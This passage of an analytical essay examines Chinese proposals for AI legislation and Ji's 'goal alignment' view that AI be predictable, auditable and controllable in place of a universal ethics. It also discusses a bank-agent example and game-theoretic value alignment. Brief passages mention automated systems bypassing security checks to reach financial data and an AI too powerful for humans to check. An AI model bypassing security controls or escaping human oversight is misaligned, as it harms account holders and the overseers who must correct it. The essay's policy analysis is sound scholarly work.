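Members of the legislature proposed a general law in 2018, 2019 and 2021, according to Weixing Shen and Yun Liu's *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* (2022), but the authorities mostly treated the proposals as subjects for research. Shen and Liu wrote that legislators faced a dilemma, because a law might soon be out of date, but without one there might be no clear answer to the problems that new technology creates. Scholars have also drafted a version, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which has no official status.

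Sun Xiaoxia, a professor at Zhejiang University who heads its institute for digital rule of law, expects China to draft a law next. In the *Twenty-First Century* essay, Sun warns against building such a law around a list of risks. Sun argues that many of these risks have a common cause, a mismatch between what a system can do (*neng*, roughly "capability") and how well it understands, reasons and corrects itself (*zhi*, roughly "judgement"). A system with strong capability and weak judgement is dangerous because it acts on unreliable conclusions.

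The danger also depends on the task (*shi*). For example, Sun says a highly autonomous model whose outputs cannot be explained may do little harm in a game but much more in medical diagnosis. A less capable system with clear limits and outputs that are easy to explain could be acceptable even in a hospital or a court. Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems by their use and consequences without making capability and maturity part of the basic classification. Sun thinks this will probably lead to too much regulation of immature systems and too little of highly autonomous ones.

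Sun therefore wants legal requirements to depend on the field and on a system's stage of development. In education and the courts, human judgement would come before efficiency. In medicine and driving, capability and judgement would both have to meet safety standards. In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and procedural justice would come first. In media and industry, efficiency could come first, subject to minimum rules on copyright, authenticity and labour protection.

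One of Sun's supporting arguments is weak. Sun says that public fear of AI tends towards the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging several events together to be more likely than one of them alone. But legislators can cover bias, job losses and loss of control in one law without assuming that all three will occur together. The chance that at least one of them occurs is at least as high as the chance of any particular one, which is a reason to prepare for several.

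The objection to fixed lists is stronger, because a list can easily miss a system that nobody foresaw. Someone who wants enforceable baselines, as Ji reportedly does, can answer that a baseline doesn't have to be a list of risks. Duties to keep logs, provide an off switch and submit a project for review apply even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong. Sun's own scheme includes such baselines in the minimum rules for media and industry. It also relies on observable qualities such as explainability and auditability, since nobody can inspect a machine's judgement directly.

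The ethics review measures show that a list can also account for fit. Their entry for highly autonomous decision systems in situations that threaten safety or health combines a capability with a task, much as Sun recommends. The ministries can revise the list without waiting for the legislature. Sun's stages would be harder to enforce because, as Sun accepts, the boundary between capability and judgement is blurred in practice. A company could dispute which stage its system had reached, and so which duties applied.

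A legislature could put the minimum duties in a statute and leave the finer distinctions to rules for each field. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University favour something similar in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They want sector-specific rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow, with "clear safety red lines" and room for experiments. They would also move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation when appropriate, to make them easier to enforce. For the woman with the video app, such a statute could make the penalty for violating the off-switch requirement more serious than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

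## Goal alignment in place of a universal ethics

The most distinctive view that others attribute to Ji is that AI governance should not depend on settling moral disagreements across countries. A national legislature can decide what an off switch must do and how heavily to punish a company that leaves it out, but no legislature can decide this for the world. A company that sells one AI system in forty countries will also meet moral disagreements that are much harder to settle.

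### The claim reported in May 2026

The only known source for this claim is United Nations University's post on Ji's Tech Week Shanghai keynote. The argument has three premises:

1. Moral values, social norms and political traditions differ greatly between civilisations.
2. A single ethical framework for advanced AI would therefore be "conceptually fragile and geopolitically contentious".
3. Countries can still agree on procedural and technical properties that work under different political and cultural systems.

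The passage concludes that governance should concentrate on "goal alignment", which means keeping AI systems predictable, auditable, controllable and structurally safe in every jurisdiction. It names Ji only in its opening sentence, on the limits of ethics debates. The rest is unattributed, so some of the reasoning may be the university's.

The first premise has support from Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), a November 2026 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. Qing writes that developed Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries treat individual and public interests as a unity and care more about fair access to development, so countries draw different red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. The division into two blocs is crude, since people within each country disagree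 about all three issues. Qing also accuses some unnamed countries of imposing a single standard of values on everyone else, which is the kind of quarrel we would expect if the second premise is right.

But the same article counts against the third premise. Qing reports that countries already agree on broad ethical aims, such as putting people first and using AI for good, yet disagree on the technical rules. Because they understand fairness and safety differently, they don't recognise each other's standards for auditing algorithms or classifying risks. They also have no common rules for reporting software flaws, which Qing says delayed the response in 2026 when flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries.

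If Qing is right, ethics is easier to agree on than procedure. Ji could answer that "AI for good" is easy to agree on because it commits nobody to anything. An audit standard is harder to negotiate, but it sets requirements that a company can fail to meet.

### Value alignment and goal alignment in one case

Suppose a bank offers an AI agent that manages customers' money. A man who has the login for his elderly father's account tells the agent to spend the father's savings on his sister's wedding.

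Engineers who aim for value alignment have to decide how the agent should interpret this request. In some families, the father's savings belong to the whole family, and refusing would be shameful. Elsewhere, a bank clerk would suspect the son of exploiting an old man. A developer who builds in one moral answer for every market will get it wrong for many customers.

Engineers who aim for goal alignment leave that question open and specify that the agent must handle similar requests in similar ways, record who asked for what, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and be unable to bypass the bank's security checks or payment limits. The last requirement addresses an existing problem, as United Nations University notes that automated systems have already bypassed security procedures and gained access to financial information. A tester in Shanghai or Lagos could check all four properties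 without deciding who should pay for weddings.

The name "goal alignment" is a little misleading, because none of the four properties gives the system a goal. The agent could predictably empty the father's account and keep perfect records of it. Something else has to rule out bad goals, presumably national law in Ji's three-part framework.

### Controllable by whom, safe for whom

The son has the login, but the father may know nothing about the request. A rule that the agent must obey "an authorised person" can't be applied until somebody decides whether the son counts as one, whether the father can overrule him, and when the bank or the police may step in. Safety raises the same difficulty, because blocking the payment protects the father from fraud but harms his daughter if he had promised the money.

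The other two properties also depend on choices. Certifying an agent as predictable requires deciding how many surprises are acceptable, and an auditor who reads the father's records intrudes on his privacy. Engineers can test whether an agent halts within one second of a stop command, but a test can't settle who may give that command, which is a question about power. Goal alignment therefore reduces how much moral agreement countries need, but they still have to agree on some things first.

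In an article that appeared in Chinese translation in 2026, Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, argues that a few powerful actors control the creation and spread of AI through undemocratic decisions. Cugurullo sees this as the problem and rejects the idea that humanity is losing control of AI. If so, making AI more controllable would strengthen the people who already control it.

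Ji had raised a similar concern in an essay for WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection from a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. He described the Chinese government's strategy as integrating dozens of large models through a unified basic model, with a "sovereign blockchain" to keep their interactions under control. He expected the result to be a much stronger "algorithm Leviathan", and compared it to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. He wrote that only due process built into AI systems, and decentralised checks and balances between different systems, could prevent its abuse.

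So in 2024 Ji did not think control was enough. Due process would give the father a right to know about the request and to object before the money went. The four properties reported in 2026 include neither right, although an audit trail would help him complain afterwards. In the 2024 essay Ji also cited, without disagreeing, Benjamin Larsen's view that making AI's values consistent across countries may be one of the century's most significant challenges. Ji may have changed his mind, or the university's summary may make his position sound firmer than it is.

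Gong Ke, a former president of the engineers' federation, argued in the preface to the same collection that AI governance should be based on ethics, with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as its foundation. Gong then asked engineers to write ethical principles into testable technical standards that work across systems. In practice, this could produce many of the same tests as goal alignment. Starting from principles lets engineers go back to them to decide which test matters more when two conflict. But it also requires governments to agree on what the principles mean, which is the problem Ji wants to avoid.

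In both 2019 and 2021, the Chinese expert committee listed human values or well-being alongside controllability, rather than choosing between the two kinds of requirement. The 2021 right to refuse or suspend an AI system is a partial answer to "controllable by whom", and it places a moral judgement in favour of individual choice inside what looks like a technical requirement. Official language still combines the two. According to Xinhua, Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and the agency's commentary on the speech adds that AI must be steered towards good. All of this is consistent with the milder version of Ji's claim, that ethics alone is not enough.

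### A defence of shared values

Some Chinese scholars think that humanity shares enough values to align AI with them. Gan and Peng (2026) argue this in unusual detail in *The goal of AI value alignment*. They reject aligning AI with a user's instructions, preferences or personal values, or with the values of any one community. That leaves the values on which all of humanity agrees, and from these they select "natural justice", which they call the only moral law that really exists.

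They define natural justice with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player who follows natural justice treats all similar encounters with the same people as rounds of one game with no fixed end, and cooperates in the first round. After that, the player rewards the others if they all behaved properly in the previous round and punishes them if anyone did not. A player who misbehaved by mistake in the previous round makes amends by cooperating, whatever the others did.

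"Cooperating" here means that the players choose an arrangement in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Among the arrangements that meet both conditions, they choose the one that gives everyone equal weighted gains.

Gan and Peng use three methods to defend this target:

- **Overlapping consensus.** They find cooperation, reciprocity and making amends in old sayings, from Confucius and Mozi to "a tooth for a tooth".
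- **The veil of ignorance.** People choose rules without knowing whose position they will occupy. Gan and Peng equate this with the golden rule and expect natural justice to win easily.
- **Social choice.** They expect it to win a global vote too, because it already has the widest support.

The three methods provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nobody held the vote, and its predicted result depends on the first method being right. Most of the sayings are Chinese. Gan and Peng take Confucius to have meant everyone when he spoke of loving people, though they acknowledge that scholars dispute this. Still, reciprocity is a much better candidate for a shared value than most of what appears in ethics codes, and Gan and Peng define it precisely enough for engineers to try to program it.

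Ji's best reply comes from Gan and Peng's own list of unsolved problems. The weights in "equal weighted gains" determine how much one person's gain counts relative to another's, and Gan and Peng say that culture sets them. Suppose a deal makes two people 100 yuan better off in total. With equal weights, each gets 50. If one person's gains count three times as much, that person gets 25 and the other gets 75, since the weighted gains are then equal (3 × 25 = 75). Both divisions satisfy natural justice. In the bank case, the agent would need to know how much the father's security counts relative to the daughter's wedding, and the two societies would still disagree about that even if they shared the formula.

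Gan and Peng also ask whether an AI would still follow natural justice if it became so powerful that humans could not affect the outcome of its dealings with them. Reciprocity gives a player a reason to behave only if others can punish it. This is also a problem for goal alignment, because a system that powerful would be hard to control.

Xu Yingjin takes a position between these two in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge of Human-Machine Alignment for DeepSeek"). Xu accepts that the people with whom AI should align disagree about values, and concludes that an aligned system should preserve harmless cultural assumptions and screen out harmful bias. Xu defines a bias as an assumption that a system keeps even when it meets striking counterexamples. Ji could welcome this definition, because auditors could present counterexamples and see whether the system adjusts. But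 the test works best for factual assumptions, since no counterexample can refute the belief that a father should pay for his daughter's wedding.

### Ji's 2019 method for weighing values

The method that Ji proposed in his 2019 article on legal argument has five steps:

1. Lawyers compile the catalogue of arguments. Ji reproduces a list of 64 by the German jurist Gerhard Struck, including the rules that doubt favours the accused and that nobody may judge their own case.
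2. They relate these points to higher values. Ji uses the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight standards, under which laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey, stable, and binding on the government itself.
3. They work out meta-rules for deciding when an argument should prevail.
4. They define a value function. Ji borrows this from the Japanese scholar Hirata, who treats a legal value judgement as depending on two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. In civil cases the function scores fairness, impartiality, speed and economy separately and then combines the scores. If the criteria conflict, lawyers also need an order of priority.
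5. They assign weights to the values.

As an example of the third step, suppose a supplier tells a buyer for years that late payment is fine, then sues over a late payment. Under one of Ji's meta-rules, the court should hold the supplier to its word if the buyer would otherwise lose more than the supplier would. The buyer's case is stronger because the supplier said this for so long, and stronger still if the supplier has an improper purpose.

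Ji suggests setting the weights by measuring how central each argument is in a network. His example has six arguments, here called A to F. A and B are each linked only to C. C is also linked to D and E, which are linked to each other and to F. The simplest measure counts links. A better one, from the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, gives more credit for links to well-connected arguments. Each argument's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores, or P₂ = R × P₁, where P₁ lists the old scores and the matrix R has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. The computer repeats this until the proportions between the scores stop changing. In the table, the highest score in each of the last three columns is set to 1.

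| Argument | Links | Score by links | Bonacich score in Ji's article | Bonacich score when the proportions settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Ji mistakenly reports that C falls from first place to third. His figure of 0.89 is C's score after a single round (8 divided by 9). With enough rounds, C reaches the same score as D and E. The error does not affect his general argument, but in a real system it would wrongly rank one legal argument below two others, which illustrates why Ji wanted experts to supervise the software.

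A more serious problem is that a well-connected argument may not be important. Lawyers may rarely discuss the rule against judging one's own case because hardly anyone disputes it. Ji also suggests ranking values by how often they appear in judgments, the media and online discussion. But in the same article he follows the American judge Stephen Breyer in warning that people exaggerate dramatic risks and neglect larger ones. Counting media mentions would build that distortion into the weights.

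The method conflicts with the 2026 position only if that position means that values can never cross borders. Ji did not believe that in 2019, when he wrote that different types of society must sometimes share standards of value and treated the UN convention on international sales contracts as a source of general rules about good faith. But that convention covers a narrow subject, and courts and arbitrators apply it to real disputes. Global AI ethics has no comparable body to settle what "fairness" means or how much weight it should have. Weights calculated from Chinese judgments would have no authority in Brazil, for example, so the method is best suited to a single legal system, or to a field where several systems share a treaty.

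In the 2019 article, Ji listed transparency, accountability and predictability among the standards of procedural justice, which he treated as a legal value. Goal alignment is then a form of value alignment with a short list of mostly procedural values. Ji can defend this list because people who disagree about family duty may still all want a record of what the bank's agent did.

### Ji on accelerationism

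People can reject universal values without sharing Ji's position. His essay *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), published in June 2026 and based on a talk he gave at a Hong Kong forum in October 2025, discusses accelerationists, who reject these values for very different reasons. They want to speed up technological change, and some want to push existing institutions to the point of collapse. Ji contrasts them with "normativists", who favour strict regulation of AI research to prevent harm. He says little about the normativists because much has already been written about them.

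Ji traces accelerationism from the British philosopher Nick Land to the American blogger Curtis Yarvin. In his account, they see universal values as the ideology of a Western elite and would replace democracy with a state run like a company. Land prefers "exit", the freedom to leave, to "voice", the freedom to object. Ji wants impartial procedures for people who disagree, and these require voice, so he shares little with Land beyond doubts about a universal ethics. Ji also describes a more optimistic movement, effective accelerationism, which promotes the unconditional acceleration of innovation. He sees its influence in American policy, including a House vote in May 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

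In the essay, Ji briefly argues that AI research must consider not only technology, facilities and industry but also the aims of human development, changing social norms and new forms of state and law. He does not mention goal alignment or propose any particular rules. The four properties of goal alignment would cover only part of Ji's agenda, because a perfectly auditable system could still serve the company-run state that Yarvin wants.
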